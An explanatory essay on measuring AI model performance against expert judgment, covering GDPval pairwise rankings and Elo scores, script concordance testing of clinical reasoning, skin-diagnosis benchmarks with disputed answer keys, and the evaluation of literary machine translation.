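GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses comparisons on a larger scale. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts graded a subset of 220. An expert in the occupation sees the request, any reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, including one by another professional, then ranks the pieces. Comparing pairs can be slow. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, each comparison took over an hour on average.

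Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. The grader also received a rubric along with the two pieces of work, so it had some criteria to judge by.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. More importantly, GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, so the 71% doesn't cover them, and experts might agree on them less often.

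GDPval's original results are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports wins both with and without ties, so readers should check which version they are looking at.

More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs the 220 tasks with its own software. It reports them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and is a stretched version of the log-odds scale. A gap of 400 points normally means odds of ten to one, so a 70% preference is worth about 147 points. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these leaders:

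| Model | Elo | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |

The margins overlap, so there is no clear winner. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, explains that a panel of language models made the comparisons, so the scores are not directly comparable with GDPval's expert results.

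An earlier version of the scale set the work of human experts at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Claude Fable 5.1 led that version in September 2026 with 1,853 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Taken literally, a gap of that size means the judges would prefer the model's work to an expert's more than 99% of the time. The gap is strong evidence that models have become far better at producing work that other models prefer. Only human experts' own comparisons can show how often they would agree.

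### What pairs cannot tell an evaluator

Comparisons alone can't show whether any of the work is good. If we add 100 to every Bradley-Terry score, the differences stay the same and so do all the predicted choices. A set of excellent translations and a set of terrible ones can therefore produce identical scores.

The level of an Elo rating means little on its own. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 2.1, it fixed the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a score of 1600. Claude Fable 5.1 fell 86 points, from 1853 to 1767, and Claude Opus 5 fell 94, from 1824 to 1730, but the gap between them grew only from 29 to 37 points.

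Comparing pairs has a serious limitation for safety decisions, because it shows which answer is better but not whether either would work. A biologist who compares two models' advice on growing a dangerous virus can say which advice is better, but both answers might be useless, or both might be dangerous. A developer has to know which is the case to decide what safeguards a model needs.

Evaluators can partly solve this by adding works whose level they know from other evidence. If a publisher has accepted one translation of a page and rejected another, evaluators can compare a model's score with the scores of both. The human work in GDPval serves the same purpose. In safety evaluations, someone still has to establish by other means that the reference work marks the level where danger begins.

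A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues report that these experts rated about half of GPT-5's answers acceptable but weaker, about a quarter unfit for use, and roughly 3% catastrophic, for instance because of a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's answer. A hospital would care far more about the 3% than about the win rate, and would need experts to rate the harm directly.

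Finally, a judge's choice doesn't show why the judge made it. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the September version of the Elo scale, though it improved on many other tests. On the usual scale, this gap means the judges preferred the older model's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Astra took about half as many steps per task. This may explain the drop, but we can't tell from the scores.

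Evaluators can ask judges to explain their choices, as OpenAI did. Its researchers grouped the explanations and found that models most often lost because they hadn't fully followed instructions. Such explanations are useful for deciding what to fix, but people can be wrong about why they chose something, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were.

Evaluators can also ask more than one question about each pair. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses a rubric to check whether the work meets the requirements, then has model judges compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately. Astra improved on the rubric and in analysis but got worse in presentation. Separating requirements from quality makes sense for tacit skills too. For example, physicians can write down that a reply must tell a parent to have their baby seen today, then choose between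 the replies that do.

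## Scoring clinical judgment against a panel that disagrees

Doctors use the term *clinical gestalt* for an unstructured overall estimate of what is wrong with a patient. This estimate can often be checked against whether the patient turns out to have the disease. Other clinical judgments have no such outcome, but medical educators have found ways to score them against a panel of doctors, even when the panel disagrees.

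### Gestalt and scored rules

Many emergency departments use decision rules that add up points for specific findings. The HEART score, for patients with chest pain, gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. According to *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, a patient with 3 points or fewer can safely go home without a stress test.

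To compare a rule with gestalt, researchers ask doctors to estimate each patient's risk before anyone knows the diagnosis, calculate the rule's score for the same patients, and later find out who was ill. If the patients the doctors call high-risk turn out to be ill far more often than the ones they call low-risk, the doctors' gestalt is valid, even if they can't explain it.

Much of this research concerns pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* cites a few studies in which experienced doctors identified low-, moderate- and high-risk patients about as accurately as the rules did. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* notes a comparison by Penaloza and colleagues in which gestalt, a doctor's overall impression of the patient, did better than the widely used Wells score.

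Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) favoured decision rules over doctors' hunches in *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*. They reviewed the records of 1,566 emergency patients who had a CT scan for a suspected embolism. Scans ordered on a hunch found one 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 26% for the scans that each of four rules would have supported. But nobody had recorded what the doctors thought, so the researchers assumed a hunch whenever the notes mentioned no rule and the patient had not had a D-dimer test, a blood test for clots. The remaining scans found an embolism 19% of the time (147 of 780), so the gap is small. Because every patient in the study had a scan, the figures leave out any embolisms that doctors missed and any patients they rightly sent home without one.

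The rules also include some of the doctor's own judgment. The Wells score gives 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and 5 points put a patient in the high-risk group. Medson and colleagues couldn't always tell what the doctor had thought, so they calculated the score two ways. They counted 844 high-risk patients when they gave everyone the 3 points, and 147 when they gave the points only to patients whose notes suggested that the doctor had considered an embolism.

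For acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related emergencies), the results vary widely. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* reports a likelihood ratio of 29 for ruling the syndrome in and 0.01 for ruling it out. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a judgment multiplies the odds of disease:

odds after the judgment = odds before × likelihood ratio

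If 10% of patients have the syndrome, the odds are 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 29 raises them to 29 to 9, or a 76% chance, and a ratio of 0.01 lowers the chance to about 0.1%. These are excellent figures, but the doctors had already seen the ECG and the troponin result, which also help determine the final diagnosis, so some of the agreement between their judgment and that diagnosis is built in.

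*Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 patients with chest pain or breathlessness in which gestalt did much worse, predicting the syndrome with an AUC of only 0.64. The researchers had excluded patients with clear signs on the ECG and anyone the treating doctor thought needed admission, so few easy cases were left. Only 23 patients had the syndrome, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. The measured accuracy of gestalt depends so much on the mix of patients that a model's accuracy means little unless doctors have judged the same patients.

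### The script concordance test

A scan can show whether a patient has an embolism, but not how far a particular finding should have changed the doctor's mind. Bernard Charlin and his collaborators developed the script concordance test in 2000 to assess this kind of reasoning, according to *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write one.

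A question starts with a short case and a possible diagnosis. Suppose a woman of 50 has been short of breath since this morning, and the doctor is considering an embolism. The question then adds a finding, such as a five-hour flight two days ago. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of an embolism, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

A panel of experienced doctors has already answered the same question, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

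credit = panellists who chose the answer / panellists who chose the most popular answer

Here is the credit if 15 panellists split 9, 4 and 2.

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2, much more likely | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| +1, more likely | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0, no change | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| −1, less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary answer key would mark six of these 15 doctors wrong. Under this key, a new doctor whose answers followed the same pattern as the panel's would average (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22) / 15 = 0.75. A score of 75% can therefore match an expert's.

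In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) reported average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for trainee specialists and 76.7 for specialists. They had first cut the test from 90 questions to 70, which may have widened the differences between the groups.

### Does the test reward caution?

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argued that nobody should score the test this way. Their most damaging objection is that people can do well by avoiding the ends of the scale. On the flight question, someone who sees that the finding points towards an embolism but answers +2 scores 0.22, while someone who ignores the finding and answers 0 scores 0.44. They reanalysed real answers and found that a person who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored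 most test-takers.

They also objected that the scoring key can be illogical. If eight panellists say that a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and seven say it makes it less likely, those opposite answers earn 1 and 0.88, while "no change" earns nothing. They pointed out that the usual reliability figures ignore the choice of panel. Another 15 doctors might split 6, 7 and 2 on the flight question, which would make "no change" the best answer.

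Supporters of the test can point out that scores rise with experience. That would be hard to explain if the test measured nothing relevant, although specialists might score higher because they are more cautious than students. Supporters can also defend the illogical key on the grounds that the test is meant for situations in which good doctors disagree. This defence is fair when doctors disagree about how much a finding matters, but weak when they disagree about whether it counts for or against a hypothesis. Evaluators could drop questions that produce the second kind of disagreement or ask the panel to discuss them.

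The advantage of caution is easier to remove. Test writers can include enough questions whose most popular answer is −2 or +2 that test takers who avoid the extremes lose points. They can also change the scoring. In *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) note that rival scoring methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures. Test writers could, for example, score an answer by its distance from the panel's average, which is 0.87 on the flight question. Answers of 0 and +2 would then do about equally badly. But when a panel is split between −1 and +1, its average is close to 0, which none of its members chose.

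In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 students explain each answer in writing and checked whether the credited answers rested on reasoning that the panel shared. Evaluators can do the same with a language model, though its explanations may be as unreliable as people's.

Recruiting a panel is expensive, and *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an attempt to use six language models instead. Their answers might be good enough for classroom practice, but using them to evaluate a language model would only measure how well models agree with each other.

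### How language models have scored

In 2025 the journal *NEJM AI* published the main study of language models on this test, by Liam McCoy and colleagues. It used 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

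| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the sets but did worse than senior trainees and senior doctors. Their scores were also much lower than the ones they usually get on multiple-choice medical exams.

Models trained to reason at length chose the strongest answers too often and often failed to see that a finding should change nothing. PcMED Project suggests that this training may make models less flexible. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest in the published version.

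A model that overuses −2 and +2 will lose credit even when it gets the direction right. It may be overconfident, or it may take "much more likely" to mean something milder than the panel does. Evaluators can measure the effect by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 and rescoring the answers. A large increase in the score would mean that the model mostly understood the findings. Rescoring wouldn't fix every error, though. McCoy says in ICT&health's *Study* that advanced models also overestimate the importance of trivial details.

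*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on 194 cases from real emergency-room notes. Each case lists three to five possible diagnoses and reveals the evidence in stages. At each stage, the model rates how the new evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, using the same five-point scale, and ranks the whole list. Two emergency doctors answered independently and a third settled their disagreements.

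The main measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes near misses less than large errors. Answering +2 when the doctors settled on +1 counts a quarter as much as answering +2 when they settled on −2, so this measure penalizes strong answers in the right direction less than the original test does. In a second run, the models also received a doctor's explanation of each piece of evidence.

| Model | Kappa | Kappa with the doctor's explanation |
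|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 |

Extra reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.2. The best model's final ranking of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.634 with the doctors' agreed answer, while the two doctors' rankings had a correlation of 0.766 with each other.

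Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to use it to update their beliefs, since the explanations added no new clinical facts. But one example explanation in the paper calls pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", which gives away part of the answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking also picked the right diagnosis more often when the evidence came in stages (70%) than when it came all at once (62%), which is odd if updating is the weak point.

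Only some of the newer models seemed to revise their diagnoses too readily. Claude 4.5 Thinking moved a diagnosis up or down 737 times, compared with 323 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 318 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its rankings also contradicted its own stated changes more often. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported that in a different kind of test, models were good at naming the diagnosis once they had all the data but struggled at the open-ended start of a case, when they had little information. More recent models generally did better.

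*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, October 2026) reports on a study in which models did poorly on cases where medical experts disagreed. The answer key may partly explain this. Suppose doctors in general are evenly divided on whether a patient needs a test, and the key records the majority view of a small panel. The key is then close to random, and even the best doctor would match it only half the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that an expert may score no better than random labeling when the reference answers are uncertain enough.

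### Keeping the disagreement in the answer key

ER-Reason's two doctors gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, but its key contains a single answer to each question. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, kept the disagreement instead. They used photographs of skin problems, with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had listed the conditions they thought possible for each case, most likely first. For one photograph, six dermatologists gave these lists:

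| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Mole, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Mole |

The usual way to get one answer from such lists is to give a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 3.33. Haemangioma therefore becomes the answer in the key.

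One AI model's top three conditions were haemangioma and two kinds of mole. Another's were haemangioma, mole and melanoma. Both are correct according to the answer key, although the first model left out melanoma, a cancer that five of the six dermatologists had listed.

Stutz and colleagues treated the lists as evidence about how likely each condition is. A program generated 1,000 sets of probabilities plausible given the lists and found the most likely condition in each. A model's score for the case is the share of sets whose most likely condition is among the model's top three. The model that left out melanoma scored 0.70, and the other scored 1.

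At least a quarter of the cases had significant uncertainty about the most likely condition. Scores were typically lower than with a single-answer key, and a model's accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of probabilities. The researchers also tried a stricter measure, which requires a model's top two or three conditions to match the panel's. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four models changed. A hospital choosing between those models could pick a different one depending on the key.

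Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This complicates safety testing, because evaluators often report a model's accuracy on high-risk cases, and the dermatologists did not always agree on which cases were high-risk.

The new scores depend on how far evaluators trust the dermatologists and which statistical method they use. Trusting the dermatologists completely produces a single correct answer again. A second statistical method, applied to the same six lists, gave the model that omitted melanoma 0.52 instead of 0.70. The probabilities also describe what dermatologists think rather than what the patient has, so evaluators should use a biopsy when it can settle the diagnosis.

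A single-answer key can also mislead developers who use it to set how cautious a model should be. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusted a skin classifier so that its list of possible conditions would include the right one 72% of the time. When they based the adjustment on single voted answers, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average, judged against the experts' full opinions.

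Scoring models this way requires storing each expert's answer separately. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare models with individual dermatologists, using a public collection in which three dermatologists had reviewed each case. The researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses came from the same dermatologist, and could use only 78 of the 318 cases that all three had considered gradable. Those 78 were harder than the rest, with more possible diagnoses and less confident dermatologists.

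### What a written case leaves out

A script concordance question might say that the patient's left calf is swollen. Somebody has already looked at the leg, noticed the swelling and decided that it mattered. The notes behind ER-Reason likewise contain what a doctor thought worth writing down. A model that reads them starts after the doctor has done much of the work of noticing and choosing what matters. The notes also leave out what the doctor noticed but couldn't put into words, such as the "look of the baby" in Militello's interviews with nurses.

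Photographs capture some of what a doctor sees in person, but often not enough. In the public skin collection, all three dermatologists considered the images good enough to grade in only 318 of 716 cases. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most disputed cases for Stutz and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to inconclusive images and missing information, and seldom to mistakes. In a clinic, a dermatologist could have felt the spot, pressed it to see whether it went pale, and asked the patient to come back in a month.

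Written cases also handle time badly. ER-Reason reveals evidence in stages, but the case writer decides what comes next. On a ward, the doctor has to decide when to look again, and may worry because a patient who was chatting at noon is silent by four.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) warns against judging AI by experts' "know-what", the knowledge that fits into a label, when the work depends on know-how. Evaluators can estimate how much a written case leaves out by comparing predictions from two groups of doctors, one that makes them at the bedside and one that makes them from the notes alone. If the bedside doctors predict what happens to the patients more accurately, the difference shows roughly how much seeing the patient adds. A model that matches the doctors who read the notes has matched only the part of the skill that can be exercised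 from a written case.

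## Evaluating literary translation

Literary translation has no independent measure of correctness, so evaluators score a translation by how closely it resembles another translation or by someone's judgment of it. The choice of method can determine which of two good translations scores higher.

### One sentence under four methods

Suppose a French novel contains the line *Il pleuvait, et elle n'avait plus personne à qui le dire*, and two translators render it like this:

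- **A:** It was raining, and she had nobody left to tell.
- **B:** Rain, and nobody left to tell.

A follows the French closely. B leaves out the woman and both main verbs, perhaps because the chapter is already about her and the clipped rhythm suits her mood.

The oldest automatic method counts the words that a translation shares with a published one, called the reference. (BLEU, the best-known version, also counts shared runs of up to four words and penalises short translations.) If the reference is "It was raining, and she no longer had anyone to tell", it contains eight of A's ten words and three of B's six, so A scores higher. If the reference is "Rain, and no one left to tell", it contains four of A's words and five of B's, so B scores higher. Both references are good translations, and published translations often differ this much. *Learning from Many Voices* (Wu, Wieting and Smith,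 2026) compared three English versions of a paragraph from *The Phantom of the Opera* and found that their average similarity in meaning was only 0.67, out of a maximum of 1.

The second method is error marking under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM. An annotator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that many later studies use:

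| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of opinion | 0 |

The score is the sum of the error weights, averaged over the annotators, and 0 is perfect. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems, not as an estimate of how much a major error bothers a reader.

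Suppose three translators find no errors in A. In B, the first marks the missing "she" as a major error and the missing verb as a minor one, for a total of 6. The second marks both as minor, for 2. The third thinks both were deliberate and marks nothing. B's score is (6 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2.67, so A wins. B could not have won, because a sentence without errors gets the best possible score and MQM gives no credit for rhythm.

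Next, the same translators rate each version as a whole from 0 to 100. A gets 80, 75 and 70, and B gets 60, 85 and 90. B has the higher average, 78 to 75, but it would have lost if the first translator had given it 49 instead of 60. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (Karpinska and Iyyer, 2023) avoids such ratings because people use the scale inconsistently, especially with longer texts.

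In *best-worst ranking*, each judge sees several translations and picks only the best and the worst. Suppose there is also a clumsy version C. The first translator picks A as best, the other two pick B, and all three pick C as worst. A simple score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

which gives B 0.67, A 0.33 and C −1. The method is quick because two picks from a set of four settle five of the six possible pairs. (Evaluators can also feed those pairs into the Bradley-Terry formula.)

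| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the first reference | 80% | 50% | A |
| Overlap with the second reference | 40% | 83% | B |
| MQM (lower is better) | 0 | 2.67 | A |
| Holistic rating | 75 | 78 | B |
| Best-worst ranking | 0.33 | 0.67 | B |

The second translator marked two errors in B and still preferred it. Her judgments are consistent, since a reader can notice a liberty and decide it was worth taking.

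### How professionals changed the rankings

MQM became the standard for machine translation largely because of Freitag and colleagues' study, which used news articles rather than literature. They took translations from a 2020 competition and had three professional translators mark the errors in each passage. In the competition, crowd workers had ranked one human translation from Chinese into English last of nine entries. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

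Error marking may not be the main reason professionals ranked the human translations highest. Freitag and colleagues also asked other professionals for a plain rating from 0 to 6, and these raters put both human translations on top too. Crowd workers using the same scale gave seventh place to the human translation that had come last. The competition's crowd workers had also compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, so they may have penalised a good translation for differing from the reference, as an overlap metric does.

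### Students, professionals and three kinds of scoring

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested the methods on literature. They collected 188 paragraphs from classic and contemporary works, along with 2,188 translations between English, German and Chinese. Some of the translations came from published books and the rest from nine machine systems. Four students with training in languages or linguistics marked errors under MQM, rated translations from 0 to 6 and did best-worst ranking. Four professional translators, two of whom had published literary translations, also rated a sample from 0 to 6.

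The researchers assumed that the published human translation was usually the best, and counted how often each evaluation method rated it above the output of the strongest machine systems, such as GPT-4o and DeepL.

| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | 42.7% | n/a |
| Rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% | 94.4% |
| Best-worst ranking | 82.1% | n/a |

A language-model judge that marked errors under MQM preferred the human translation only 9.6% of the time, even with instructions adapted for literature.

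Expertise seems to matter a lot for ratings, but students did nearly as well as the professionals once they only had to pick the best and worst. Part of that improvement probably comes from the task format. Two translations can tie if both get a 5 or neither has any marked errors, and a tie counted against the human translation. In best-worst ranking, judges have to choose even when their preference is slight. The students also ranked only four or five translations at a time, whereas their ratings covered every system.

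An ordinary reliability check would not have revealed the students' difficulty with ratings. On the passages that both groups rated, students agreed with professionals about as well as they agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.36 and 0.35, respectively). But on average, professionals rated human translations 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, while students rated them only 0.4 points above.

The professionals also objected to counting errors at all, because they sometimes omit something or shift a meaning on purpose to make the English or German work better. Counting errors can also miss weaknesses. The students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, but Zhang and colleagues still considered these weaker than the human ones in wording or style.

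The study's main weakness is its assumption that the human translation is better. If a machine's paragraph was really the best, a judge who recognized this would have lowered the method's score. The assumption was reasonable for most 2024 systems but is harder to defend for current ones. The study also usually had only one evaluator of each kind per language pair, so the 94.4% reflects the taste of very few people.

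### When error marks and overall impressions agree

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data on how error marks relate to holistic ratings. Professional translators assessed over a million words of literary translation in seven language directions. They marked errors under MQM and also rated their overall impression from 0 to 100. Four models produced the translations, and the study compared each model's first draft with its revisions under three methods. The table shows the scores for the drafts and the effect of the most successful method, simply asking the model for a better version. MQM scores here run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

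| Model | MQM, draft | Holistic, draft | MQM change | Holistic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 | 69.3 | +12.2 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 | 75.5 | +4.4 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 | 78.4 | +7.8 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | 77.5 | +5.6 | +2.0 |

The two measures ranked the four models' drafts the same way. They also agreed on the order of the draft and three revisions for every model. An evaluator who only needs to rank systems over a lot of text could therefore probably use the cheaper holistic rating. But the same people gave both scores, and marking the errors on a page probably influenced how they then rated it. Using a separate group of translators for each measure would have made a stronger test.

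For three of the four models, the revised translations scored higher overall than the drafts because their style, terminology and fluency were better, though they were slightly less accurate. GPT-5.2 lost 1.2 points for accuracy and gained 6.5 for style and terminology.

Tan and colleagues also had professionals compare DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions directly, one quality at a time. Excluding ties, they preferred the revision for fluency 97.5% of the time and for accuracy 76.1% of the time, although the revisions had done slightly worse on accuracy in the error marking. The smoother style may have made the revisions seem more accurate, a halo effect. However, the direct comparison covered only German and Spanish, and the preference for the revision's accuracy differed greatly between them (52% and 93%), so something about the Spanish translations may be the explanation instead.

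### Automatic judges and creative solutions

Overlap metrics have a poor record of matching human judgments of literary translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a systematic review of literary translation by language models (Maharianto, 2026). Seven of the reviewed studies reported both overlap scores and the judgments of experts or readers, and the two broadly agreed in only one study.

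Newer automatic metrics don't need a reference translation, but they tend to favour literal translations. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite recent work in which these metrics and smaller language-model judges scored literal versions of idioms above idiomatic ones. They also cite *Creativity bias* (2026), by Gerrits and colleagues, as evidence that language-model judges may penalise creative solutions in literary translation. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' study, the human translations followed the original's sentence structure least closely, and the language-model judge, which mostly tracked accuracy, preferred GPT-4o's translations.

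Zamaraeva and colleagues' own study used 71 lines from five Soviet comedies, which fans had chosen in online polls. Russian speakers still quote the lines as jokes. In one film, a kindergarten director dressed as a wolf introduces himself to the children with a menacing rhyme. Claude Opus 5.5 first translated the rhyme accurately as prose, ending with "I know a thing or two about piglets". Given a short note on why the line was funny, it rhymed "so grim and gruff" with "I know my stuff". An annotator looking only for changes of meaning might well prefer the prose version.

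The researchers had two models translate each film six times, once without help and once with each of five kinds of help. One of the researchers, a former professional translator, scored the jokes without knowing what help, if any, the model had received. The table gives the average correlation between her ranking of the six versions and the automatic rankings.

| Automatic method | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Opus 5.5's translations |
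|---|---|---|
| Three neural metrics, whole film | −0.31 to −0.18 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Same metrics, jokes only | −0.67 to −0.31 | −0.55 to −0.09 |
| Language-model judge, whole film | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Language-model judge with notes, jokes only | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A few dozen jokes hardly affect an average over thousands of subtitles, which helps explain the low figures for whole films. It doesn't explain why the neural metrics did even worse on the jokes alone, where they tended to give the highest scores to the versions closest to the Russian. The whole-film judge's prompt already included an instruction not to penalise creative departures, but that wasn't enough to fix the judge.

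The successful judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a note on each joke and a reference translation, both approved by a person. Like the descriptions of individual stories in Spangher and colleagues' study, the notes put into words something that general criteria miss. But they also biased the judge. In one film, GPT-5.2 used the notes badly and turned the sarcastic "Some cook you are!" into insults such as "You kitchen menace!" The human evaluator ranked the translations made with notes last, while the judge ranked them above everything except the approved references.

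The evidence is limited because it relies on one human evaluator, who had also approved the notes. On individual jokes, the judge's scores correlated with hers at only about 0.44. Another judge, GPT-5-mini, had the same notes but never penalised a lost rhyme in a lottery slogan. A team using a judge this way should check its scores against a person's on a sample of the hardest passages.

### Translators or readers?

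Most people who read a translated novel can't read the original, so it may make sense to have such readers judge translations. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 keen readers and gave them the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English. Each opening was about 8,000 words and came in two versions, the published translation and one by a system that combined Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each opening had two readers, who read both versions in full and, at least a day later, compared them again in passages of about 300 words.

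Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole openings (63%) and 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages (68%). Only the second result is statistically significant, mainly because it is based on far more judgments. Preferences also varied widely between books. Readers chose the machine translation in 88% of passages from one novel and 4% from another.

When judging whole openings, the two readers of a book preferred the same version in only 6 of 15 cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. They agreed on 64% of short passages, and on 80% of those where both had a strong preference. Judging a long text is closer to how people read, but two readers are far too few for it.

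Readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 pairs. In 28 of the 30, they believed that the version they preferred was the human one. They may have assumed that the better text was human, or they may have enjoyed a text less because they suspected it was machine translated. Evaluators could separate these effects by telling randomly chosen readers that a version is human. Professional translators are better at recognising machine output and may also mark it down because a machine produced it.

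Automatic metrics did badly again. One of them, LiTransProQA, has a language model answer 25 questions that experienced literary translators helped to select. Slator's *QA-Based Evaluation Takes on Literary AI Translation* reports that it matched human judgments better than earlier metrics in its developers' tests. On Ferstler and colleagues' passages, it gave the machine translations an average of 0.996 out of 1 and the human ones 0.920, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with the readers' preferences. Questions approved by translators may not capture what readers care about, or the model may have answered them badly.

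The case for using translators as judges is that readers who don't know the source language can't tell whether a translation is faithful. Some of Ferstler and colleagues' readers preferred the machine's "bento containers" to the human translator's "plastic containers", but they couldn't know which was closer to the Japanese. Another reader disliked the machine's phrase "his legs refuse obedience" in a Polish novel. Only someone who reads Polish could say whether the original is equally strange. If it is, the smoother human version has lost something. A translation could also change the plot without an English-only reader noticing.

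Translators know the original, so they can't read the English as someone new to the book would. They may forgive an awkward sentence because they can see what it was meant to convey. Bilingual readers without professional experience can check the meaning, but the bilingual students in Zhang and colleagues' study had trouble recognising the better translation unless they compared versions directly.

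These studies don't show how often the three groups disagree about current translations, because none gave all three the same recent texts. The groups agreed when the difference in quality was large. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai et al., 2022) found that literary translators and English-only writers and editors both strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's. The preference for human translation may still hold in languages other than English. In a small trial by Ferstler and colleagues, which used two books and five readers, the human version was preferred in 103 of 111 passages in Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese.

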